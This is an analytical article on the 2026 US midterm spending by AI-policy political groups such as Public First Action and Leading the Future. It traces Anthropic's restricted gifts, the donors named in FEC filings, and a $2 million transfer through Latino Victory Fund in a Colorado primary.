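The most obvious benefit of choosing a former member is access. Stewart left Congress in 2023, so many of his former colleagues were still there during the 2026 campaign. One of them, Celeste Maloy, was the chief lawyer in his congressional office before winning his seat. Defending Our Values spent nearly $880,000 on ads for her in one week of June 2026. Stewart said that Maloy had to answer questions about AI legislation like any other candidate before the PAC endorsed her. That may well be true, but few groups would have known so much beforehand about how she worked.

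Carson left the House in January 2005, and most of the members he served with have since left too. His more useful contacts probably come from the Pentagon and from two years of lobbying with ARI. He is also a moderate from a conservative state, which helps when he tells Republicans that AI rules are not a progressive project.

Leaders from both parties also give a group credibility within each party. A Republican candidate may not want to explain a donation from an AI safety group but can easily explain support from a former Republican congressman. Leading the Future instead chose leaders who know how to run a large ad campaign. Its two strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, are experienced political professionals, and Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, according to Fortune (2025). Voters have rarely heard of such strategists. Public First can hire them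 too, while its founders go on television and call members of Congress.

Finally, former members give the cause spokespeople from outside the AI safety field. In Oregon in 2022, the candidate, his main donor and several of his early supporters came from the same small circle, which made the effort easy to caricature. Stewart came from outside that circle. Carson was less of an outsider by the time Public First began. Carson (2025), *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, covered unanswered questions about bioweapons, Chinese chipmaking, the energy needs of data centers and the future of democracy. In it, he criticized policymakers for paying too much attention to generative AI. The talk showed that he knew the field's arguments well but did not agree with all of its priorities.

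Choosing leaders from both parties does not change who funds the groups. Phil Lyman, Maloy's opponent in the Utah primary, attacked her for accepting help from a committee backed by Anthropic's money. "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner," he said. Although Stewart was about as local a messenger as a national super PAC could find in Utah, Lyman focused on the donor.

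Theodore Schleifer of the *New York Times* called the contest between the two networks "effectively a proxy war between two of the biggest A.I. companies," Anthropic and OpenAI, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*. This is partly unfair to Carson, who was asking for AI audits and cloud controls about two years before Anthropic gave Public First Action any money. The gift can explain how he came to lead an operation of this size, but not why he holds his views. Citation Needed also mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business, and the bipartisan founders have no good way to disprove that.

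Carson has at least criticized the release of powerful models in general. A news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes growing concern in Congress about the Anthropic models Mythos and Claude Fable. Carson told the reporter that companies can't just release such systems "into the wild with no government concern." But Anthropic has also called for binding rules, so his comment is weak evidence of his independence from the company. His position on a bill that Anthropic opposed and other safety groups supported would be better evidence.

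Outsiders also can't learn much from the founders' names about who chooses races, hires pollsters and approves ads day to day. They can learn some of this from the super PACs' reported payments to staff and consultants, and later from the nonprofit's Form 990, which must list its officers and best-paid employees.

Some supporters of a bipartisan pair will dislike half of its candidates, a problem that a single-party group avoids. In a comment on a Transformer article, the newsletter One Thousand Means accused the network of supporting "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. It also said that spending in contentious Democratic primaries was alienating possible allies on the left. Carson and Stewart can reply that a federal AI law is unlikely to pass with only one party's votes. That is a good reason to work with both parties, but it does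 not show that they chose the right candidates.

### Groups with other kinds of leaders

Guardrails Alliance tried to build a movement that more obviously took a political side. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched the super PAC on June 18, 2026, with money from tech employees, labor unions and parents. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the midterms, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Thomas wanted the group to be a "political home" for people who feared that AI companies opposed to regulation were trying to buy elections. She said it was not trying to match Leading the Future's spending.

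That message is hard for Public First to use, because it could face the same accusation over its money from Anthropic. Guardrails Alliance could also appeal to tech workers already angry at their employers over military and immigration contracts. But two Democratic operatives with union money are unlikely to persuade many Republican legislators. Guardrails Alliance's first major expense was $250,000 for Alex Bores, the Democrat whom Public First was already supporting in Manhattan.

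Slashdot's *New Super PAC Aims to Rally Tech Workers to Help Limit AI* reported that the group presented itself as a populist movement funded by small donations. It would have needed 100,000 donors giving $50 each to have $5 million on its first day, so larger gifts probably supplied much of the money. Anyone can check this later, because super PACs must name each donor who gives more than $200 in a year and report smaller gifts as a total.

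You Can Push Back, another committee that supported Bores, had a much simpler design. Its money came from Chris Larsen, the billionaire co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, who spent $3.5 million on the race. The American Prospect also describes him as an investor in Anthropic. The committee addressed Democratic primary voters in one Manhattan district, and Larsen is the person news reports associate with it. Like every political committee, it had to name a treasurer when it registered with the FEC, but a treasurer might keep the books and have no say in strategy.

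A committee with one donor can act quickly because it has no coalition to consult, and voters can learn exactly who paid. But opponents can focus their attacks on that donor, and Larsen has both a crypto fortune and a financial interest in an AI company. His political spending extends beyond AI and the Democratic Party. He has also put millions into a climate group that ran ads "from a MAGA perspective" against Republican critics of solar subsidies, according to *Crypto Billionaire Taps Scandal-Tarred Crypto Critic To Meddle in GOP Primaries*, a report in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. A donor can apparently tailor ads to either party's voters without recruiting a former congressman from each.

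The Alliance for Secure AI tries to shape public opinion rather than buy campaign ads. Its founder and chief executive is Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who helped organize the early Tea Party movement. The nonprofit began work in June 2025 and aims to educate the public, policymakers and journalists about advanced AI, according to *Shifting the Narrative*, a very friendly profile in International Business Times. In the profile, Steinhauser complained that everyone was selling AI as a miracle cure and few people were asking "what we might be giving up along the way."

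The Alliance opposed both the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and Trump's later executive order. It has accused Meta and OpenAI of failing to protect children. In March 2026 it launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts jobs lost partly because of AI, according to *Alliance for Secure AI*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Steinhauser can discuss these subjects with conservatives without first explaining what an advanced model might do in five years. Like Public First Action, the Alliance can keep its donors private, although that matters less when a group isn't paying for election ads.

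### Daniel Eth's forecast

In the week after the launch, the AI policy writer Daniel Eth considered whether a smaller network could compete with Leading the Future. He had expected the AI industry to become about as dominant in Congress as crypto unless something changed, and in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* he argued that Public First had changed the outlook. The *New York Times* had reported that the group planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million, which Eth thought could offset more than $100 million from the other side.

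Eth's main reason was that each extra campaign dollar buys less than the one before. Voters learn from the first ads in a primary that a candidate exists, while later ads have to change the minds of people who already know both names. A sensible group also enters the most important and winnable races first. Leading the Future may therefore spend its last $50 million on a ninth week of ads or on a race that hardly matters to it. Public First would never reach that point and could spend nearly all its money on better opportunities.

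Suppose, as an illustration, that a group's influence grows with the square root of its spending, so each extra dollar adds less influence than the one before. A group with $50 million would then have about 71 percent of the influence of a group with $100 million. The real relationship is unknown, but the group with less money will still have less influence as long as more spending adds some. Declining returns can therefore narrow the gap between the networks but not close it.

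Eth thought public opinion would do that. Voters in both parties were suspicious of AI and wanted more regulation. A politician may go against voters when rich donors are on only one side of an issue, but siding with voters is easier when there are donors on both sides. Eth also believed that most politicians privately agreed with the public and were tired of the technology companies. Even Leading the Future's spending might help its opponents, since a public fight between two super PACs would make more voters pay attention to AI.

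He added two smaller points. Leading the Future would probably spend some of its effort on other causes, such as helping AI companies get energy and overcoming local opposition to data centers, while Public First could work only on safeguards. Politicians had also always known that big technology companies might spend heavily against them, but they had not expected the companies' opponents to raise half as much, so the opponents' arrival would change their calculations more.

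Eth's argument applies better to the total effect of the two networks than to a single frightened legislator. A House member who fears the treatment that Fairshake gave Katie Porter cares more about whether somebody will defend her than about whether the last few million dollars were good value for the donors. Carson addressed that fear in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), promising that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." Money makes the promise believable, and $80 million was well above the founders' original goal. But Public First cannot defend everyone, so a legislator also has to believe that it will choose her race.

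Eth also suggested that Public First's donors might match the industry dollar for dollar instead of relying on getting better value for their money. He wrote that early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI could afford it, and that perhaps Anthropic itself could contribute. This would have brought more money from the people whose involvement made the network look like one side of a dispute between AI companies. Eth considered how support from Leading the Future might hurt a candidate, and he had already noticed Bores campaigning on its opposition to him. He gave less thought to whether Public First's support could also hurt candidates.

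Some evidence for the first half of that idea appeared before the New York primary. In June, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto method did not work for AI and that Bores had gained support after Leading the Future attacked him. That fits Eth's view that industry money could become a liability. But Bores was also receiving millions of dollars in help by then, so it is unclear how much of his rise came from voters' dislike of the industry and how much from Public First's ads.

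## Raising money and deciding which donors are named

Anthropic contributed, as Eth had suggested it might. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, the largest disclosed gifts to the network. Anthropic did not allow either gift to be spent on campaign ads. Most news reports missed this restriction for two months, and some still missed it in the summer.

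### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift in a post on February 12. The company wanted leading developers to be open about how they manage risks, and it opposed preemption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. It also supported export controls on chips and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side, while few groups were mobilizing people and politicians who understood the stakes. It did not mention any limit on how Public First Action could use the money.

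Reporters assumed Anthropic's $20 million gift would pay for campaigns. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) said the company was spending the money "to back U.S. political candidates." The headline on Birnbaum's Bloomberg story also said the money would go to candidates. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described a committee "backed by Anthropic" that was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores. The mistake was easy to make because Public First Action had announced its ads for Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts on the same day as the gift.

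In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. A spokesperson replied that the company had barred the money from being used "to influence federal elections," which made it a restricted gift. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned the limit before, and Transformer admitted that it, like everyone else, had assumed the money could be spent on federal elections. It argued that the confusion had probably helped the network, because a rich backer made Public First look like a match for Leading the Future, which could attract other donors and reassure nervous politicians. Nothing shows that anyone planned this, but both organizations had two months to correct the wrong headlines.

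The correction spread slowly. In June, Michigan Public's NPR report *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* still described Anthropic as backing the super PACs defending Bores. By late October, Sledge (2026) was reporting in The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company's money could not go to elections.

When Anthropic announced the second gift on July 21, it said that neither donation could influence an election for "federal, state, or local office" (Anthropic, 2026). The April statement covered only federal elections. Under that wording, Anthropic's money could have paid for Public First Action's ads for Blackburn, because she was running for governor. The spokesperson may have left out state races because the question concerned federal law. Without seeing the gift agreement, outsiders have to rely on statements from the company and the network. The network's spokesman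 confirmed the restriction in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

Even if everyone followed the restriction exactly, Anthropic's gifts could still increase Public First Action's election spending. Suppose the group had planned to spend $10 million of unrestricted donations on polls and policy ads. If Anthropic's money covers those instead, the group can send the $10 million to its super PACs. The gifts also raise the amount that tax rules allow the nonprofit to spend on campaigns. Under the usual reading of those rules, if it spent all $40 million from Anthropic on public education, it could spend just under $40 million from other donors on elections.

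The group still had to raise that money from other people. Jobs and Democracy PAC alone had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). In April, Transformer had doubted that donors would supply the money and suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger," which now looks too harsh.

### The network's own totals

Carson told the *New York Times* in February that his group had raised nearly $50 million. When Transformer asked in April whether he meant the nonprofit or the super PACs, a spokesman did not answer and would not say how much of the money could go to elections. That same month, Carson told Axios that Public First Action had more than $50 million on hand. The three super PACs had reported less than $3 million between them at the end of March, so nearly all of the $50 million must have been in the nonprofit's accounts,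 which outsiders cannot check.

On June 30, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, which included the New York primary. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February, so if the total is right, other donors had given more than $60 million. Anthropic's July gift would have brought the total to more than $100 million. After the election, Public First said it had spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

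Outsiders can check only parts of these figures. Anthropic has confirmed its own $40 million. The super PACs' filings are fairly reliable, since false reports carry penalties. Public First PAC, for example, reported raising $4,910,450 in the first half of 2026, including $1 million from Public First Action. The network is the only source for the rest of the $80 million until the nonprofit's tax return appears. Carson had a reason to choose the largest number he could defend, since a large total supported his promise to protect officials.

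Leading the Future also announced larger totals than it reported in its filings. In April it claimed more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, but by the end of June its main super PAC had reported raising only $75 million, according to the Washington Examiner. Unpaid pledges and money for the affiliates may explain some of the gap. Pledges can fall through, as the Brockmans' reportedly did. Hashim and Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC then reported no new donations for the third quarter.

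### The donors with names

Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) names eight donors for April through June, and other filings add several more. The largest gifts from individuals to the network's three super PACs were these:

| Donor | Employer given in the filings | Total | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 | Public First PAC, with $5,000 to Defending Our Values PAC |
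| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 | Public First PAC |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 | $400,000 to Public First PAC and $100,000 to each party's PAC |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 | Public First PAC |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 | Public First PAC |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 | Public First PAC |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 | Public First PAC |
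| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Todor Markov | Meta | $50,000 | Jobs and Democracy PAC |

Amodei's gift got most of the attention, but Lofgren, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave slightly more. Leike, who runs a safety research team at Anthropic, left OpenAI after complaining that it cared more about "shiny products" than safety. Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and that Leading the Future in particular had motivated him. Daniel Ziegler, another Anthropic employee, gave $790,000 to DREAM NYC, a super PAC he created outside the network to support Bores.

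Six people from Anthropic gave Public First PAC $3.15 million between April and June, about 93 percent of what it raised in those months. All except Amodei gave in June, in the two weeks or so before the New York primary. During the quarter, the committee gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily on Bores. The reports that Anthropic's money funded the ads were therefore wrong about the company's own funds, but much of the money did come from its employees. The law treats a company and its employees as separate donors, though a voter who worries about Anthropic's influence might not see them that way.

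### Donations straight to campaigns

Employees of AI companies also gave hard money. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analyzed FEC records through the end of March 2026 and found 302 donations from Anthropic staff, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI staff, worth more than $300,000. Many of the largest OpenAI donors appeared to work on safety. The average Anthropic donor had given more than $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. The three most generous had given more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000 across several campaigns.

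These figures are approximate. Donors report their own employers, and one person listed under OpenAI had left for Anthropic in 2024. Campaigns do not have to name people who give $200 or less. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose employees had donated to some of the same candidates, but anyone can repeat the count with the FEC's data.

A campaign can usually do more with a dollar than a super PAC can. It can hire organizers and hold rallies, and it knows which message the candidate wants to send. A super PAC has to guess that message because it can't legally coordinate with the campaign, and it also has to pay its own staff and consultants. In the weeks before an election, federal law requires television and radio stations to charge candidates their lowest advertising rates, but super PACs aren't entitled to those rates.

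Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates want a fully funded campaign first and outside help second. If an outside group makes a foolish ad, the candidate suffers for it and cannot take it off the air. Hard money may also annoy voters less, because it comes in small amounts from many people. That advantage isn't reliable, though, since the hard money for Flynn's campaign in Oregon came largely from outside the state and he still looked like an outsider's candidate.

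The disadvantage is the legal limit of $3,500 per election. Matching Amodei's one gift would take 286 people giving the maximum in a primary. Even so, Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 by the end of March and $263,000 by mid-October, according to the *Anthropic* page of Transformer's donation tracker for the later figure. The page also listed $202,199 for Scott Wiener and $191,863 for Manny Rutinel, who had written state AI laws in California and Colorado. A House campaign can pay several organizers for a year with $200,000.

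All seven candidates on that page are Democrats. The network's super PACs spent money on both parties, but the company's employees mostly did not split their own hard-money donations that way. That is unsurprising for people who live in San Francisco, but it gives Republicans a reason to doubt that the movement is as bipartisan as its leaders. AnthroPAC, which Anthropic set up in April for employees' donations, may change this a little, because Transformer expected it to support candidates of both parties. It had collected about $360,000 by October.

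### Is Anthropic paying for rules that help it?

Critics say Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told NPR that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic in a small group of companies and investors that have given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. The Center calls this an effort to elect candidates who will advance the donors' preferred policies. That description fits Amodei's gift better than the company's restricted ones, but the Center's broader point, that a company that stands to make a fortune from AI is paying to influence how the government regulates it, applies even when the money isn't spent on elections.

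Anthropic could benefit in several ways. Safety rules cost money, and a company that already does most of what a law requires will have to change less than its competitors. Export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to compete. Anthropic also wants the government to act against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a better one without permission. That would protect its main product from copying. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Campaign Legal Center values each at close to $1 trillion, so even a small advantage could be worth far more than $40 million.

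Anthropic denies that the policies are for its benefit and says they would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." It wants transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, exempting smaller companies. In July it said that transparency was no longer enough and asked for independent testing, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. Some competitors object that such rules would slow American companies and help China, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

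The exemption for small companies is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but not to the charge about OpenAI, which would face the same rules. The demand for a power to block releases is harder to explain as self-interest. Reuters noted that federal requirements could reduce AI companies' profits if they delayed new models, and Anthropic's models would be among the first that a regulator examined. Still, Anthropic risks little by asking for a strict law while Congress is not about to pass one.

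Anthropic's lobbying on a bill that is close to passing would provide better evidence. If its lobbyists defended the blocking power and the penalties in private while the company had a model waiting for release, that would be hard to reconcile with the critics' account. If they quietly asked for weaker penalties, or supported only the export controls, the critics would have a strong case. Lobbying reports show that Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, but they will not settle this because companies do not have to disclose which changes they requested.

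Commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for the gifts from donors who do not work at Anthropic, though these gifts are a small part of the money from named donors. Woolverton and an OpenAI employee who gave $5,000 were helping a network that Anthropic, their employers' competitor, also funded. Cohen works at a university. The two networks' policies are also closer than their ads make them seem. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law, which is almost the position Anthropic took in February. Anthropic may have influenced him, or it may have picked a group that already agreed with it. Carson's earlier work at ARI makes the second explanation more likely.

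A rule that benefits Anthropic can also benefit the public. The more serious risk of depending on a donor like Anthropic may be that nobody in the network proposes a rule the company would strongly oppose.

### What secrecy costs

Some donors have good reasons to want privacy. Carson told CNBC that his group had received money from employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. An OpenAI employee may not want colleagues to know that they oppose a network funded by the company's president. If Public First Action had required every donor to be named, some of these people would probably have given less or nothing. Cohen, who made his own gift public, told Transformer that sending money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard."

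Candidates also benefit, because they can accept help without having to answer for each donor. This may help them keep votes. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. The poll may overstate the effect, because Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that campaigns against AI money in politics, helped to run it, and people often tell pollsters that something would change their vote when it would not. The poll's description fits Public First PAC as well as Leading the Future, since Public First PAC has taken $1 million from the head of an AI company.

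The poll also supports disclosure. If so many voters would care who paid for an ad, hiding the donors withholds information they would use in deciding how to vote. Transformer concedes that openness about AI models is meant to reveal dangers, while openness about campaign money is meant to prevent corruption. A group can consistently want the first without providing the second, though the comparison is awkward.

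Secrecy also hurt the network, perhaps unexpectedly, because Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, and reporters and opponents treated it as the source of all the money. Citation Needed described the network as "funded chiefly" by the company. In Utah, Phil Lyman attacked Celeste Maloy over Anthropic's money, although the company had barred its use in her race. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) noted that the AI companies emphasized their independence from the political groups. That independence is hard for voters to believe in when no other large donor to the nonprofit has been named.

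Public First Action could have reduced this problem without revealing any donor's identity by publishing how much of its money came with restrictions like Anthropic's, how much it could spend on elections, and what share came from people who work at AI companies.

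## Tracing the money from public filings

Public First Action has not published those figures, but an outsider can work out some of them from its super PACs' reports to the FEC. The easiest way to start is to pick one ad and trace the money back toward whoever paid for it.

### From an ad to a donor

On April 24, 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) notified the FEC of online ads for Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running for the House in Ohio's 7th district. The committee had paid Bryson Gillette, a firm in Santa Barbara, California, $18,000 to make the ads and $57,720 to place them. It listed both payments under April 22.

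A reader has to open the committee's regular reports to find out where the $75,720 came from. Even those reports don't show which donations paid for the Poindexter ads, because every donation goes into the same account.

The dates of gifts and transfers sometimes allow a better guess about where a donor's money went. Public First PAC, the committee that may support either party, had $445,842 at the start of April. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million on May 4, and no other large gift arrived for a month. Between May 22 and June 3, the committee sent Jobs and Democracy PAC $1.3 million in three payments, so at least $850,000 of that must have been Amodei's. Five more people gave $2.4 million in total from June 8 to June 11. On June 12, less than two weeks before the New York primary, the committee sent Jobs and Democracy PAC another $2 million. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about four-fifths of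 its advertising money on Alex Bores, so most of these donations probably ended up in his race.

Dates are no help with Public First Action's money, because the trail ends at the nonprofit.

### How much of the money has no donor's name

Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, two pages of its campaign finance tracker, list the committees' receipts through September 30, 2026. Sorted by source, in millions of dollars, they look like this:

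| Source | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values PAC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 15.40 | 7.94 | 23.34 |
| Public First PAC | 4.05 | 0.30 | 4.35 |
| Other named donors | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| No source listed | 1.04 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Total raised | 20.74 | 8.41 | 29.15 |

Public First Action provided 80 percent of the two committees' combined funds. It provided 74 percent of the Democratic committee's funds and 94 percent of the Republican committee's.

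The $4.35 million from Public First PAC can be traced further. That committee raised $4.91 million, $1 million from Public First Action and the rest from individuals. Transformer's tracker shows no further receipts for it in the third quarter. The three committees together took in $29.7 million, excluding transfers among themselves. The nonprofit gave $24.3 million of that, which raises its share to 82 percent. Named donors gave about 15 percent.

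The remaining 3 or 4 percent is unexplained. The donors listed on the Jobs and Democracy PAC page add up to about $1.04 million less than the committee's total receipts. The page includes gifts as small as $1,000, so a large donor is probably not missing from it. The difference could be refunds from vendors or television stations, which committees also report as receipts.

Repeating the sum requires searching under several names. The nonprofit appears in the data as "Public First Action," "Public First Action Inc" and "Public First Action, Inc," while Public First PAC registered as "Public First." The PAC also reported the nonprofit's $1 million under "other federal receipts," a line meant for items such as dividends and interest, so a reader who checks only the contributions line will miss it.

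Professional trackers make mistakes with this data too. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* showed the three committees raising $9.2 million and spending $20.8 million on ads, which would have required enormous debts. In October, Citation Needed still credited Jobs and Democracy PAC with $2.9 million in receipts, and its list of the nonprofit's gifts stopped at April 16. The $2.65 million filed under "Public First Action" and the gifts from named donors add up to $2.9 million, so the tracker had apparently missed the $12.75 million filed under "Public First Action Inc."

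The trackers also disagree about how much was spent for Bores. Citation Needed counted $13.2 million, Transformer counted $15.03 million, and NDTV Profit reported $15 million. Sledge, working from federal records, found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, which fits Citation Needed's lower count better. A tracker can miss a late notice, or count an ad twice when a committee reports it first in a notice and again in a quarterly report, so only the filings can settle the difference.

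By early December, Transformer had updated its spending figures through December 1, but its donor lists still ended on September 30. The committees' post-election reports, due on December 3, cover donations and spending through November 23 and could change the shares slightly. Defending Our Values PAC was still buying ads in the fall, since its independent expenditures by December 1 exceeded its total spending through September. But named donors would have had to give the two party committees $4.2 million between October 1 and November 23, with nothing more from the nonprofit, to lower the nonprofit's share from 80 percent to 70.

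### The $63 million

After the election, NDTV Profit reported that Public First had put more than $63 million into the midterms, "according to the group's numbers." Jobs and Democracy PAC reported $18.49 million in independent expenditures by December 1 and Defending Our Values PAC reported $7.88 million, for a total of about $26.4 million. Public First PAC reported none. The group's figure is more than twice that total, and public records account for only a little of the difference.

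| Spending | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures by the two party committees | $26.4 million | FEC notices and reports |
| Gifts to Latino Victory Fund, another super PAC | $2.0 million | Public First Action's spokesman |
| Other spending by Jobs and Democracy PAC to September 30 | At least $1.6 million | Its total spending minus its independent expenditures |
| Public First PAC's running costs to June 30 | $0.08 million | Its second-quarter report |
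| Unexplained | About $33 million | |

Overhead at the super PACs can explain only a little of this gap. Public First PAC's overhead from April through June was small: $45,000 for accounting, $15,000 for a communications consultant, just under $2,000 for a law firm and $403 in card fees. The nonprofit, which does not file regular reports with the FEC, probably pays for most of the network's staff, offices and polling.

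Issue ads are the most likely large expense outside the $26.4 million. They include the ads Public First Action paid for praising Josh Gottheimer and Marsha Blackburn. Some of this spending appears in public records. Television and radio stations must post records of many issue ads in an online file run by the Federal Communications Commission, and Google and Meta keep public libraries of political ads. Adding up the entries station by station is slow, and nobody appears to have published a total for this network.

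The tax limit on the nonprofit's campaign work also suggests that the $63 million included issue ads and other policy work. By September 30, Public First Action had given about $26.3 million to its own super PACs and Latino Victory Fund. If it follows the usual reading of the limit, under which less than half of its spending may go to campaigns, it needed to spend at least as much again on other work. Those two amounts, plus what the super PACs had spent from other sources, total about $56 million, which is most of the $63 million. This is only an inference, and it assumes that the group counted its policy work as part of the midterms. But if the whole $63 million had been campaign spending, the nonprofit would have needed nearly as much again for other work to stay within the limit.

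Anthropic's money fits the same explanation. The company barred its $40 million from being spent on elections, so any part of the $63 million that came from Anthropic had to pay for something else. In a press release, a group can still describe an October 2026 ad about AI policy as part of a midterm campaign.

Some of the rest probably went to other committees and to state races. NDTV Profit reported that the group backed 17 congressional candidates, but the two party committees' filings show spending in support of only 13, so at least four received help another way, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) quotes the group as saying it "strongly supports the work of state and local legislatures" on AI. Spending on state candidates would appear in state records, which a search of the FEC's website does not cover.

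The nonprofit's Form 990 for 2026 will narrow this down, because it has to list the group's spending on political campaigns and name the political organizations it paid. If the group uses the calendar year, the form is due in May 2027, or in November with the automatic extension. Until then, the $63 million is the group's own estimate of its work and should not be compared with another group's filed spending. Public First's $63 million and the $54 million or more that NDTV Profit gives for Leading the Future add up to about $117 million, which is more than the $79 million that *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites for spending by all AI super PACs on congressional races.

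### Latino Victory Fund and the Colorado primary

Public First Action's $2 million for Rutinel would have been very hard to find before the vote. Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's AI law as a state legislator, was running against Shannon Bird in the Democratic primary for the 8th congressional district. Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to mobilize Latino voters and elect Latino candidates, reported spending $1 million on ads for him and $1 million on ads against her. The ads began on June 9, and Rutinel won on June 30. The next day, Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed that Public First Action had given Latino Victory Fund the $2 million.

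Neither group had announced the gift. Latino Victory Fund did not have to report it until later in July, so voters could see who was running the ads but not where the $2 million had come from. They could not have learned the source from the ads that Transformer found on Google and Meta, which were about immigration, prescription drug costs and voting rights. One attacked Bird for opposing a state bill to stop local authorities from cooperating with immigration agents. On the day of the primary, Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million.

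Transformer described the arrangement to Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, without naming the groups. Ports said it was relatively uncommon for one political committee to send money through another that had its own electoral history. She compared it to a "pop up" super PAC, which forms so close to an election that it does not have to name its donors until afterward, and grouped it with other "tactics we're seeing for groups to conceal where the money came from." A group aligned with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, had recently sent $5.3 million through two committees in Illinois and disclosed it only after the state's primary.

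Public First's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, confirmed the $2 million and said he expected Latino Victory Fund to include it in its next report. He added that Public First Action "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the ads. Latino Victory Fund and Rutinel's campaign did not respond to Transformer.

The second part of the spokesman's answer matters legally because federal law forbids contributing in another person's name. Transformer did not accuse either group of breaking the law. The sums match suspiciously well, with $2 million received and $2 million spent in one race, but that does not prove that anyone gave an instruction. Latino Victory Fund had endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, eight months before its ads appeared, so it already supported him and may only have lacked the money.

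Public First also had ordinary reasons to use this route. About 40 percent of the district's residents are Latino, and Ports noted that a group like Latino Victory Fund may be better at turning out voters there. Another possible reason is more awkward. House Majority PAC, the Democrats' main super PAC for House races, had discouraged the large AI groups from spending in Rutinel's primary, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Transformer. Sending the money quietly through a Latino group would have avoided an open quarrel with the party, though no public evidence shows whether that was the motive.

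Voters could have learned that some people in AI wanted Rutinel to win. You Can Push Back, the committee funded by Chris Larsen, had openly spent more than $976,000 for him, and employees of AI companies had given his campaign more than $250,000. But Public First Action's gift was larger than the two combined, and its donors are unknown. After the primary, the network operated openly through Jobs and Democracy PAC, which reported spending $599,445 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent whom Rutinel beat in November.

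In California, Public First had already worked openly through someone else's committee. It supported Wiener's run for the House through a super PAC funded by Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, and other people in technology. Transformer reported that voters could learn of this support well before election day, but gave no figure for it. Public First could therefore have used an intermediary in Colorado without keeping its role secret. A press release when the ads began would have disclosed that role, and the network had issued similar announcements for Blackburn and Pete Ricketts in February. Even then, a Colorado voter would have learned only the name of a nonprofit with private donors.

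### Should a group that demands openness name its donors?

In April, two months before the Colorado primary, Transformer argued that Public First Action's secrecy was ironic because transparency was the group's top demand of AI companies. At that point, the nonprofit had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors. By the end of September, the total had reached $24.3 million, which made the criticism stronger.

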